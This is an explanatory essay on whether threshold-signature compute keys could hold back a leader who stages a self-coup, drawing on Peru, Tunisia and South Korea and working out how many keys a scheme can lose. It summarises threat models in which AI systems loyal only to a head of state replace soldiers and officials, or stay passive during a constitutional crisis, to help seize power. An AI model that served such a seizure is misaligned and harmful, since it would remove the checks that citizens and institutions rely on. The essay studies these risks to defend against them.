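# Who should hold the keys to AI compute if a head of government stages a self-coup?

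## What is a self-coup, and what is a key to AI compute?

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, is an illegal move by a sitting president or prime minister, backed by force or the threat of it, to shut down or override another branch of government. Peru went through one in 1992 and Tunisia from 2021, and a South Korean president tried and failed in 2024. Researchers who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that the largest AI computing clusters should run only with the cryptographic consent of several independent parties. Each party would hold a secret key, and a cluster could not run without enough of the keys. As far as public sources show, nobody runs such a scheme yet.

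If AI comes to do much of a government's work, a leader who breaks the constitution will want the clusters that run it, and the people with keys to those clusters may be among the few who can withhold them.

### Self-coups and their neighbours

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) sets out criteria for a self-coup. The chief executive must organise the act, so a spontaneous riot does not count. The act must be illegal and involve coercion or the threat of it. It must target another branch of government, in practice the legislature or the high courts, and aim to suspend or impede that branch so that the executive gains power or stays in office longer.

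An act can count as a self-coup even if the leader does not close any institution. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele entered the Legislative Assembly with 50 armed soldiers and police after its members had delayed a loan for his security plan. He gave them a week to approve it and threatened to dissolve the assembly, then backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count this as a failed self-coup. The coercion does not have to come from soldiers either. They mainly argue that Donald Trump attempted a self-coup on 6 January 2021, when a crowd of his supporters stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the election he had lost. Other observers have called that day an insurrection, a mob invasion or a legitimate protest, depending largely on how much of the crowd's conduct they attribute to the president.

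In a self-coup, the chief executive carries out the coup and stays in office, whereas in a military coup, officers or other members of the state elite remove the chief executive. The difference is awkward for anyone holding a key, because everyone knows after a military coup that the government has changed, but after a self-coup the same person signs decrees in the same office and gives orders to the same ministries. Generals can bring down a government with their own troops, but a president may have no force of his own, and courts and legislators will not voluntarily comply with unlawful orders. He therefore needs accomplices among party leaders, judges, police, civilian groups and, above all, the armed forces, whose support largely decides whether he succeeds.

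A self-coup also differs from what the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his power gradually and mostly within the law. He gets a loyal majority to pass the laws he wants, stretches emergency powers, or calls a referendum on a new constitution. Both may have the same result, and one may lead to the other, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues distinguish them because the procedures differ.

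Some people use "self-coup" more broadly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, treats it as a synonym for "executive coup" in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *46* (2025). His leading example is Venezuela, where the dismantling of democracy took many years, and he concedes that this usage makes it hard to say when the coup happened. The narrower sense suits the question of keys better because the leader acts on a particular day, when every keyholder has to decide what to do. Slow erosion still matters, because a leader who has spent years filling courts and agencies with loyalists may have chosen some of the keyholders himself by then.

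The illegality of a self-coup may be disputed even on the day it happens. Presidents in Indonesia, Gambia and Ecuador declared states of emergency to justify closing legislatures or courts. A keyholder would probably receive an order citing an emergency law, and might have to judge whether the order is legal before any court has ruled.

### Signatures, thresholds and chips that check

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power. Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips that developers use to train the most capable AI models and then run copies of them. A cluster often contains thousands of chips, which work as a single system and usually sit in one data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments look to hardware when they want to control AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are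 easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and withhold, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making them.

Digital signatures would turn physical control into cryptographic control. A signer has two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the private key. If someone alters the message, the check fails. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key in any practical amount of time, so long as the underlying mathematics holds. However, the check establishes only that someone used the key, so a signature that a judge gives at gunpoint would still pass.

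A threshold signature divides the power to sign among a group. *FedPoP* (2025), which uses the technique for another purpose, gives the usual definition, in which the scheme splits the signing key into *n* shares and a minimum number of shareholders, here called *k*, must take part to produce a valid signature. With five shares and a threshold of three, any three holders can sign. The signature does not reveal who took part. In a self-coup that could help or do harm, since the executive could not tell from a valid signature which holders had refused to sign, and the public could not tell which had given in.

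This part of the scheme uses established cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), has issued a public call for threshold schemes to assemble reference material on them. A simpler alternative is the multisignature, in which each party signs with a separate key and the verifier requires all or a set number of the signatures. Under either method, a *compute key* is a secret signing key (or a share of one) whose signature counts towards permission to run a cluster. Its *keyholder* is the person or institution that controls it, and the *threshold* is the number of keys, *k* out of *n*, that must be used to sign.

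The chip must also be made to depend on the signature. Ansari, whose survey of the field is discussed below, considers the engineer James Petrie's design the most detailed. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits across each AI chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. Every circuit has a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers up. The circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve. The authoriser signs a licence, which is a permission for that particular number, and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the counter goes up by a fixed amount. The counter then drops by one with each operation, and the circuit stops working when the counter reaches zero. Each licence fits only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse an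 old licence.

Petrie estimates that each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The public key would be part of the wiring, so an executive staging a self-coup could not make the chips accept a new key of his own by decree or by a software update. He would have to get hold of the existing private keys, physically defeat the circuits, or buy different chips.

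### The proposal for multiparty control

Sastry and colleagues combine these pieces in a proposal they call multiparty control. Several parties would share control of a "start switch" for large computing jobs, or a third party would hold it. The hardware and software of AI chips would begin a job only if all the parties had signed it. The parties would in effect have votes and vetoes over the riskiest training runs and over some uses of models after training. For a domestic scheme, Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as the holders.

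The paper deals with dangerous AI and hardly at all with lawless presidents. Its list of key holders reflects their task, which is to judge the risk of a training run, and includes no legislators or judges. The list seems less suited to a self-coup. A regulator often belongs to the executive branch or depends on it for appointments and money, and an auditor is a private firm within reach of the police. Only the international body is outside the country, and it may have no control over chips the government already has.

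Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for requiring more than one authorised person. In the United States, though, the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, so the locks protect against a rogue officer or a thief but not against the head of government.

Sastry and colleagues call multiparty control speculative and say that only extreme scenarios may justify it. Dividing control over which jobs can start makes it harder for one actor to do something drastic alone, but it also gives every party with a veto great power over a technology that others want to use. They note that well-meant veto rights have blocked useful projects elsewhere. Key holders also cannot judge a job without knowing what it is, while developers will want to keep the details secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge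 proofs, a technique for proving a statement about something without disclosing the thing itself. Judging jobs is even harder in a self-coup, since a job that serves a purge may look on paper much like ordinary government work.

Later work has added some detail on the hardware and less on the politics. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. One proposed use is requiring several states' approval for large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) places multiparty control in a later phase of an agreement among the states that produce advanced chips. Both papers deal mainly with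 rivalry between governments rather than with a government that turns on its own parliament.

Petrie's paper on off-switches does not cover who gives authorisation, and it leaves consent by several parties to future work. He does recommend requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, as a precaution against theft. The main adversary he considers is a well-funded group outside government that tries to unlock chips in secret. An executive after a self-coup is roughly in the position of a state that physically possesses the chips and attacks them openly, which Petrie calls the ambitious case.

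*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and rates their technical readiness. It gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four ratings, "speculative", and notes that no prototype exists. It rates Petrie's off-switches one level higher, as still requiring research and development. The open questions it lists include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what should happen when a signatory does not respond. An unresponsive signatory is a nuisance in most commercial or diplomatic uses, but may be the central problem after a self-coup, because the signatory may have been jailed.

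Ansari also cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years to get enough of them into service. If work began now, a scheme of this kind would be ready in the first half of the 2030s. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats the finding that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. There is some disagreement about the main obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits hardware governance more than technical feasibility does. For multiparty control in particular, Ansari's view seems safer because there is no working system to adopt yet.

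*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the control of AI agents, comes closest to the political question. Its design also runs chips on signed licences, and it states outright that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. The holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a minimum number of stakeholder representatives acting together. The paper rightly treats this choice as a basic assumption on which the security of everything else depends, because better circuits cannot make up for keyholders who all answer to the same person.

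### Why a leader would want the compute

The case for worrying about this comes mainly from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the old observation that even dictators depend on other people to carry the rifles, process the arrest warrants and keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. The report regards the reluctance of soldiers and officials to follow illegal orders as one of the crucial checks on power throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that check. A leader who can replace staff with AI systems that obey only him no longer has to persuade anyone, and if the public goes on strike, he can replace the strikers too.

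In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with only 10 per cent of the systems loyal if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who studies military coups and argues that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win. A small force that moves first and meets no visible resistance can therefore persuade the rest to join it.

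Forethought adds a second advantage, exclusive access. A head of state who alone could use the best systems for strategy, persuasion and hacking would outmatch a legislature and courts that lacked them. In Forethought's short scenario of an executive coup, which depends on this access, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new agency. He has sole use of a huge AI workforce, which helps his party win landslide elections. He watches the population, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyber attack that he blames on a foreign power so that he can invoke emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own, and nobody is left who can seriously oppose him.

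By the criteria of Pion-Berlin and colleagues, much of this story is erosion, and only the last step is a self-coup. By then the keys might be of little use, because a leader with that much control over elections and prosecutions could have made sure his friends held them. In this scenario the keyholders' best chance to stop him comes at the start, when the new agency takes over the clusters and the leader still needs signatures from people he did not choose.

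These arguments are all about the future. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. AI could replace soldiers and officials only if governments had also put such systems to work in armies and ministries. Contributors to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, start from the more modest claim that progress in AI will tend to strengthen the executive against the other branches unless policy counteracts it. They too call their claim a hypothesis, and no past case tests either claim.

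Past cases support the objection that a self-coup doesn't need AI. Pion-Berlin and colleagues identified 31 self-coups and attempts between 1951 and 2021, and none of the leaders had machines that could replace an army. When President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992, the army surrounded the building with tanks. A committee of judges and legislators with the keys to every computer in the country would not have stopped the tanks, because compute keys could deny a leader only the advantage that AI adds.

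How much withholding compute helps depends on the people the AI would have replaced. If soldiers and officials would have refused the leader's orders, withholding compute keeps him dependent on them, so their refusal still matters. If the army supports him, he can still succeed without the AI, as Fujimori did. The keys also control only AI that has to run on the locked clusters, so they can't stop a drone that runs on its own chip.

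The leader might also abolish the scheme first. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority might remove safeguards once they become inconvenient. Forethought accepts the point but replies that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, especially when other powerful actors would lose from their removal and can resist it. A compute key is that hard to remove only if, after the leader has closed the legislature, its holder is still free, still has the key and is still willing to defy the executive.

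In a self-coup, a key is *captured* if the executive gains control of its use, whether by seizing it or by winning over, threatening or replacing its holder. A key is *silenced* if nobody can use it because its holder is detained, in hiding or cut off from communication. A keyholder who avoids both is a *surviving keyholder*. If the chips stop unless someone renews their permission (*default-off*), withholding a signature is enough to stop them, and a keyholder can do that even from prison. If the chips run until enough keyholders order them to stop (*default-on*), the survivors must find one another and sign while the police are looking for them. Even under default-off, they must be able to sign if they want hospitals or other lawful users to keep their computing. Choosing among legislators, judges, regional governments, foreign parties and ordinary citizens as keyholders therefore requires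 asking both who could still refuse to sign and who could still act.

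## Why did self-coups succeed in Peru and Tunisia and fail in South Korea?

No key scheme is in use, so the evidence about who could still refuse or act has to come from self-coups fought over parliament buildings, courtrooms and barracks. Researchers have collected many cases, but they disagree about how many self-coups there have been and how often the leader wins.

### How often self-coups succeed

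Pion-Berlin and colleagues started from a register of 943 coups and self-coups between 1949 and 2019, compiled by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, and removed cases that looked more like ordinary coups, which left 31 self-coups. Leaders of dictatorships succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts, while presidents in democracies succeeded in only 2 of 7. Both attempts in parliamentary democracies succeeded, and three more attempts took place in monarchies. These figures add up to 33, perhaps because they include El Salvador in 2020 and the United States in 2021, which happened after the register's last year.

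Seven cases are too few for a success rate of 2 in 7 to reassure a democracy with a president. If the attempts were independent trials with the same odds, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 4 per cent to 71 per cent. Recoding one failure as a success would raise the rate from 29 to 43 per cent, and some of the coding is debatable. Pion-Berlin and colleagues define a failed attempt as one that is quickly rebuffed and costs the president his office, yet they count Bukele's attempt as a failure even though he stayed in office. Their breakdown by regime also implies four successes among the nine democratic attempts, but their list of cases has three.

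Other researchers find far more self-coups. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight datasets with Goldsmith's own research and lists 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) lists 83 between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that elected leaders alone had attempted 46 since 1945. More than four in five of those succeeded.

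The gap comes largely from definitions. Goldsmith looks for rapid moves by which a leader illegitimately keeps or extends power, in any kind of regime. His definition may include acts that involve no soldiers and break no clear law. He notes that scholars don't agree even on where and when self-coups have happened. Zhu counts only leaders who stay beyond the term they started with. Peru therefore enters Zhu's dataset with the 1993 constitution, which let Fujimori run again, rather than with his closure of congress in April 1992. South Korea's 2024 decree would count only if it had prolonged the president's term.

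Chin and Wright count illegal attacks on elections and opposition parties as self-coups. About 40 per cent of their cases are attempts to undermine an election or keep the winner from taking office, and only a quarter involve a declaration of emergency. This probably explains much of the difference between their success rate and the 2 in 7. A president who has a rival disqualified on false charges doesn't need to send troops into parliament, so generals don't have to decide whether to obey.

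The underlying records keep changing too. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* now covers 1,161 events, most of them ordinary coups. According to its version notes, the Center added 47 events after examining Colpus, and it downgraded a December 2022 event in Brazil from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. Any success rate for democracies therefore depends on a few dozen cases at most, and researchers are still reclassifying some of them.

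It is safer to design a key scheme around the higher rates. Compute keys would matter if the leader was still in charge a week later, which is the usual outcome on Chin and Wright's figures, but hardly at all if parliament reversed the self-coup overnight. Chin and Wright find that a third of all attempts by elected leaders took place in the past decade.

### What the army decides

Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied nine attempted self-coups in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Their main finding is that self-coups succeed when the military backs them and fail when it does not.

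| Country and year | What the leader did | Armed forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1958 | Dissolved the assembly and declared martial law | Supported him | Assembly stayed shut |
| Uruguay, 1973 | Replaced congress with a council of state | Supported him | Executive gained power |
| Peru, 1992 | Dissolved congress and the courts | Supported him | A compliant congress took over |
| Guatemala, 1993 | Moved against congress to avoid impeachment | Refused | President resigned |
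| Indonesia, 2001 | Declared an emergency and tried to dissolve parliament | Refused | President lost office |
| Ecuador, 2005 | Declared the Supreme Court dissolved | Withdrew support | President fell and the judges stayed |
| Gambia, 2016 | Declared an emergency after losing an election | Refused | President stepped down after neighbouring states intervened |
| El Salvador, 2020 | Took soldiers into the assembly | Supported him | President backed down after a court ruling |
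| United States, 2021 | Encouraged a crowd that stormed Congress | Refused | Congress certified the election |

Every leader who succeeded had the army's support. Of those who failed, only Bukele had it. That is a strong pattern for nine cases, but it does not establish what caused what. In Ecuador, congress voted to depose President Gutiérrez a few weeks after he moved against the court. The army abandoned him only when he refused to leave, so it was enforcing a decision congress had already made. If Naunihal Singh is right that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, army support is partly a result of success as well as a cause of it.

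The categories are also coarse. The US armed forces count as having refused, although Trump never gave them a direct order to help stop the certification. "Support" can mean anything from planning the operation to obeying an order slowly. Chin and Wright put less weight on the army alone, saying that overt military support helps but is not always decisive, and that most failures happen when military and party leaders both defect.

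An army's reasons for obeying matter to anyone choosing keyholders, because a regulator or a judge might obey for the same reasons. Grewal (2024) argues in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that powerful, politicised armies are the most likely to stage their own coups, whereas weaker, apolitical ones are more likely to help a president carry out one. One reason is self-interest, since a president can win over a neglected army with modest rewards. In Tunisia, President Kais Saied made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the response to covid and promoted senior officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held.

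The other reason is professionalism. Officers who have learned to stay out of politics and obey civilians may see refusing an order as interfering in politics. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". Officers in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, where the armies had been more involved in politics, were less reluctant to refuse.

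Peru is an awkward case for the tendency Grewal describes, because its armed forces had themselves governed the country from 1968 to 1980 and still backed Fujimori. The point about professionalism is still a warning for designers of a key scheme. They would probably look for conscientious, non-partisan officials, who may be the most reluctant to defy an order that looks lawful. Grewal proposes giving officers a court or legal office to which they can refer doubtful orders, since they can't be expected to judge every order's constitutionality themselves.

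### Peru, 1992

Alberto Fujimori's party had only a handful of seats in congress. In 1992 congress resisted his demand that it approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers against terrorism. On the evening of Sunday 5 April he announced on television that he was dissolving congress and reorganising the courts. Army tanks kept members out of the congress building, and soldiers confined the presidents of both chambers to their homes. The armed forces' high command declared its support for Fujimori. Most legislators understood what had happened only after the army had closed the building and sided with him.

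The courts went next. Within days Fujimori had dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges and every member of the Tribunal of Constitutional Guarantees, which could otherwise have ruled on his decrees. Later in April he dismissed more than a hundred other judges and prosecutors, and he used a further decree to stop them from challenging their removal in court. The judges who remained, together with the replacements he appointed, worked under his rules. (He also dissolved the elected regional governments.)

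The ousted legislators tried to set up a rival government. Some of them met privately, declared the presidency vacant, and on 21 April swore in the first vice president, Máximo San Román, as president at the Lima bar association. San Román had been abroad on 5 April and opposed the closure of Congress. He had a serious constitutional claim, since he was the elected successor and Fujimori had just broken the constitution. But he had no troops, ministries or budget. Fujimori stayed in the palace, and officials kept taking his orders.

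The only attempt to restore constitutional government by force came from inside the army. On 13 November, officers led by General Jaime Salinas Sedó planned to seize Fujimori, but the authorities arrested them first. Nine days later, Peruvians elected a new congress to write a constitution, as Fujimori had promised under foreign pressure. His allies won a majority, and the old congress never returned. As Zhu recounts, Fujimori won re-election in 1995 under the new constitution and ruled until corruption and human rights scandals brought down his government in 2000.

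### Tunisia, 2021 to 2022

Saied, a constitutional scholar, took longer and gave more legal reasons. On 25 July 2021 he invoked Article 80 of the constitution, which allowed a president to take exceptional measures against an imminent danger. He froze parliament for 30 days, lifted its members' immunity and dismissed the prime minister. But Article 80 required parliament to remain in session throughout such a period. It also let members ask the Constitutional Court, after 30 days, whether the emergency still existed. That court did not exist, because Tunisia's politicians had never agreed on its judges.

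Soldiers closed off the parliament building that night and turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, when he arrived in the early hours of 26 July. An officer who doubted the order's legality had no constitutional court to consult, a situation close to the one Grewal's remedy is meant to prevent. In August Saied extended the freeze indefinitely, and in September he set aside most of the constitution and began to rule by decree.

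The ordinary courts kept hearing cases, and for six months Saied left in place the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversaw the appointment and discipline of judges. In February 2022 he announced that he was dissolving it. Police locked its offices, and he replaced it by decree with a temporary council whose choices he could veto.

Parliament's main act of defiance came on 30 March 2022, eight months after the freeze, when members met by video and 116 of the 217 voted to annul Saied's exceptional measures. He dissolved parliament the same day and called the session an attempted coup, and the authorities opened investigations into members who had taken part. The vote did not change how the country was run. The soldiers had no decision to make, because the members were at home and the parliament building was still shut.

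On 1 June Saied gave himself the power to dismiss judges by decree and removed 57 of them. In July voters approved a new constitution that gave the president much greater powers. In August an administrative court suspended most of the dismissals, but the justice ministry did not reinstate the judges. Tunisian judges could thus still meet and rule against the president more than a year after the self-coup, but by then his ministers could ignore them.

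### South Korea, 3 to 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition-majority assembly. Since he took office, the assembly had introduced 22 motions to impeach officials, and one of its committees had passed a budget for 2025 that contained only cuts. On the evening of 3 December, he briefly told the prime minister and nine cabinet members that he was about to declare martial law. They had no real chance to discuss it, and the prime minister and the relevant ministers did not countersign the proclamation.

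Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:29 pm, according to Newsday (2024). It was South Korea's first such declaration since 1980 (CSIS, *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*, 2024). At 10:40 the main opposition party called an emergency session of the assembly. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, soon headed there too and joined the call to annul the decree, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*.

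Martial law took effect at 11 pm. The army's chief of staff, General Park An-su, became martial law commander, and his command was to oversee all administrative and judicial functions (The Korea Times, 2024). At 11:28 the military announced a decree banning political activity, including that of the National Assembly, local councils and political parties. But under South Korean law, the president must end martial law if a majority of the assembly's members request it (Reuters, *South Korea's short-lived martial law*). The outcome therefore depended on whether more than half of the 300 members could get into the chamber.

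Yoon tried to stop them. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an English translation of the Constitutional Court's judgment, sets out his orders. He telephoned the national police chief six times, and the police sealed off the assembly completely. Some members climbed over the walls, and others never got in. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey, including his climb over a fence, and asked citizens to come and help. The 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, also climbed a fence. By around midnight more than 150 members had reached the grounds, but many who had arrived after the troops were struggling to get to the main chamber.

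Soldiers had meanwhile landed by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. DW reported that protesters and lawmakers' aides blocked their way and staff barricaded the chamber. Yoon wanted the troops to act before enough members were present for a vote. Kwak Jong-keun, the commander of the special forces at the scene, later told lawmakers that Yoon had called him directly and asked him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he did not carry out the order, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*.

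The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and several party leaders. Officers also tried to trace a recently retired chief justice and former Supreme Court judges. Other soldiers entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems.

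Woo opened the session at 12:35 am. At 1:02, just over two and a half hours after Yoon's broadcast, the members voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. Security forces began leaving within minutes.

Yoon took more than three hours to give way, and the decree formally remained in force until he did. Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos* puts his second address at 4:29 am, a few minutes later than the Newsday account. He said he accepted the assembly's demand and had ordered the troops to withdraw. His cabinet then met and lifted martial law at about 4:30, six hours after it began. The soldiers who left at one o'clock had apparently treated the vote as binding well before the president did.

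### Why soldiers obeyed only the Korean assembly

More than half of all members of parliament voted against the president in both Tunisia and South Korea, but only South Korea's parliament prevailed, so a majority alone does not explain the different outcomes.

Timing probably mattered more. The Korean assembly voted while soldiers and officials were still working out what was happening and who would win. Peru's legislators swore in San Román 16 days after the closure, long after the high command had backed Fujimori. Tunisia's members voted after eight months, when every ministry was used to rule by decree. Both parliaments were slow because troops had shut their buildings on the first night. In South Korea, some members reached the assembly before Yoon's forces, which never gained control of the chamber.

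The Korean vote also required less of the soldiers. The law explicitly allowed the assembly to end martial law, so an officer who went home after the vote could say he was following the rules, and he did not have to accept a new commander-in-chief. San Román's supporters were asking Peruvian officers to desert one president for another, which in practice meant risking a fight with fellow soldiers. Officers with the professional habits Grewal describes would find it much easier to stop an operation than to change sides.

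But the vote could not have happened if the troops had carried out their orders energetically. The Constitutional Court found that the assembly had been able to act quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police were passive. Kwak's refusal came before the vote, so the vote cannot explain it. It seems that reluctant troops and a determined crowd gave the members time to vote, and that the vote then gave the troops a lawful reason to leave. This broadly fits the finding of Pion-Berlin and colleagues, except that the Korean army never openly refused, but obeyed the first orders and failed to complete the later ones.

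A later case in Peru supports this account. On 7 December 2022, another president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving congress. No tanks came, and congress met in its chamber and voted to remove him the same day. Police arrested him. Grewal lists this among the self-coups that failed because the military refused to take part. Castillo's announcement was of the same type as the one in 1992, and the main difference was that soldiers did not close the congress building this time.

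Other explanations are possible, and three cases are too few to tell which is right. Fujimori and Saied were popular when they acted, and Yoon was not. Chin and Wright call it very unusual that Yoon seems to have launched his attempt without prior support from his party's leaders. They also attribute the failure partly to South Korea's decades of democracy, although they count two successful self-coups there, by Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980. A better-prepared president might have detained the speaker and the party leaders before going on television. If so, the failure of the 2024 attempt is much weaker evidence that Korean institutions are strong.

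San Román's oath and the Tunisian online vote failed because soldiers and officials did not act on them. A compute key would not depend on their cooperation in the same way, because the chip would check signatures automatically. If the 116 Tunisian members had held enough keys, they could in principle have stayed at home and withheld permission to use the chips, even without the army's support. That advantage would last only as long as they kept the keys from the president, and Saied had eight months to look for them. In Seoul, officers were trying to locate some of the most likely keyholders within hours.

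### The trials of Yoon Suk Yeol

The assembly's first motion to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December 2024, but a second passed a week later (The Korea Times, *Timeline*, 2024). Impeachment suspended him from his duties, but he kept control of his armed guards. When investigators came to arrest him in January 2025, the presidential security service blocked the entrance to his residence with human shields and buses. Investigators arrested him later that month, and he became the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested and indicted.

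On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. All eight justices agreed that his declaration of martial law had no legal basis, and they rejected his argument that he had meant it only as a warning to the opposition. According to the judge Eungi Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025), one of the nine seats was empty, removal needed six votes, and two more justices were due to retire on 18 April. The court took 111 days to decide the case, and if it had waited another two weeks it would have lost its quorum. A president with enough allies in the right positions might have been able to delay the ruling until then.

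The criminal cases have taken longer, and the most serious one is still open. In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court made one of Yoon's convictions final, upholding a seven-year sentence for using the security service to resist arrest, denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, and falsifying the martial law proclamation and later destroying it. The Seoul High Court had raised the sentence from five years in April. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) and Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court finalizes 7-year sentence for ex-President Yoon*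 (2026) both report the seven-year sentence.

In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. A court sentenced him to 30 years in June 2026, and the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to 23 on 4 December. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) explains that the appeal judges read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, as requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. They still found that he had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law. His former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, also received 23 years, and the former counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, received 10. Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation after suspended sentence upheld*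 (2026) reports that an appeal court upheld a suspended sentence in November 2026 in an unrelated case about false statements in his 2022 campaign.

If the drone ruling stands, it matters for any scheme that makes an exception for national emergencies. Keyholders might have to decide whether to sign during a crisis that the president himself had provoked. South Korean courts, with full powers of investigation, took about two years to reach a judgment on whether their president had done so.

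## How many keys can an executive capture or silence before the scheme fails?

On the night of Yoon's decree, Korean officers had 14 people to locate. If several of them had held compute keys, the effect of finding three or four would have depended on the signing threshold and on what the chips do when nobody signs. Designers can calculate how many lost keys a scheme can tolerate, but they have to guess how many an executive could reach.

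### When the chips stop unless enough holders sign

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that each licence in a default-off scheme could require signatures from a set number of different parties. Suppose there are *n* keys and a licence needs *k* signatures. After a self-coup the executive has captured *c* keys and silenced *d*, which leaves *n* − *c* − *d* survivors. The worst case is that captured keys sign whatever the executive wants and nothing that anyone else wants. He then has exactly *c* signatures, so he cannot run the cluster as long as

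*c* < *k*.

This condition does not depend on how many keys the executive silences, because a holder who refuses to sign withholds her signature whether she is free or jailed. He gains only if he can make her sign or give her key to someone who will.

Lawful users, such as hospitals and universities, depend on the survivors. They can keep their computing only if

*n* − *c* − *d* ≥ *k*.

Here, silencing a key does as much harm as capturing it. If the condition holds, enough keyholders remain to sign, but they would still have to find one another and agree.

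The smallest number of keys that satisfies both conditions follows directly. Keys come in whole numbers, so *c* < *k* means that *k* is at least *c* + 1. The survivors must number at least *k*, so they must number at least *c* + 1 too. Adding back the captured and silenced keys gives

*n* ≥ 2*c* + *d* + 1,

and a scheme with exactly that many keys and a threshold of *c* + 1 meets both conditions. In words, the survivors must outnumber the captured keys. Withstanding one capture takes three keys with a threshold of two. Withstanding two captures and three silenced keys takes eight keys with a threshold of three. Five captures take eleven keys with a threshold of six, even if the executive silences nobody.

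The scheme needs two extra keys for each captured key and one for each silenced key, because a capture both adds to the executive's total and reduces the remaining holders'. With the minimum number of keys, exactly *k* holders remain, so one who is too frightened to sign can stop all lawful use. Designers would be sensible to count some timid holders as silenced from the start.

### Choosing the threshold

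Sastry and colleagues would require every party to sign, as would *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. With nine keys and a threshold of nine, a single holdout keeps the executive from using the cluster. But a single missing holder also cuts off everyone else, so the scheme is very unreliable for users such as hospitals that need the cluster to keep running.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the other extreme for agreements between states. A licence from any one of a group of major states would keep the chips running, so they would shut down only if all those states withheld their signatures. This would stop rivals from disabling a country's chips. Within one country, it would be nearly useless against a self-coup, since the executive would need only one loyal keyholder.

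Between these extremes, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a licence. (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If five of nine must sign, four refusers leave five people who can still sign.)

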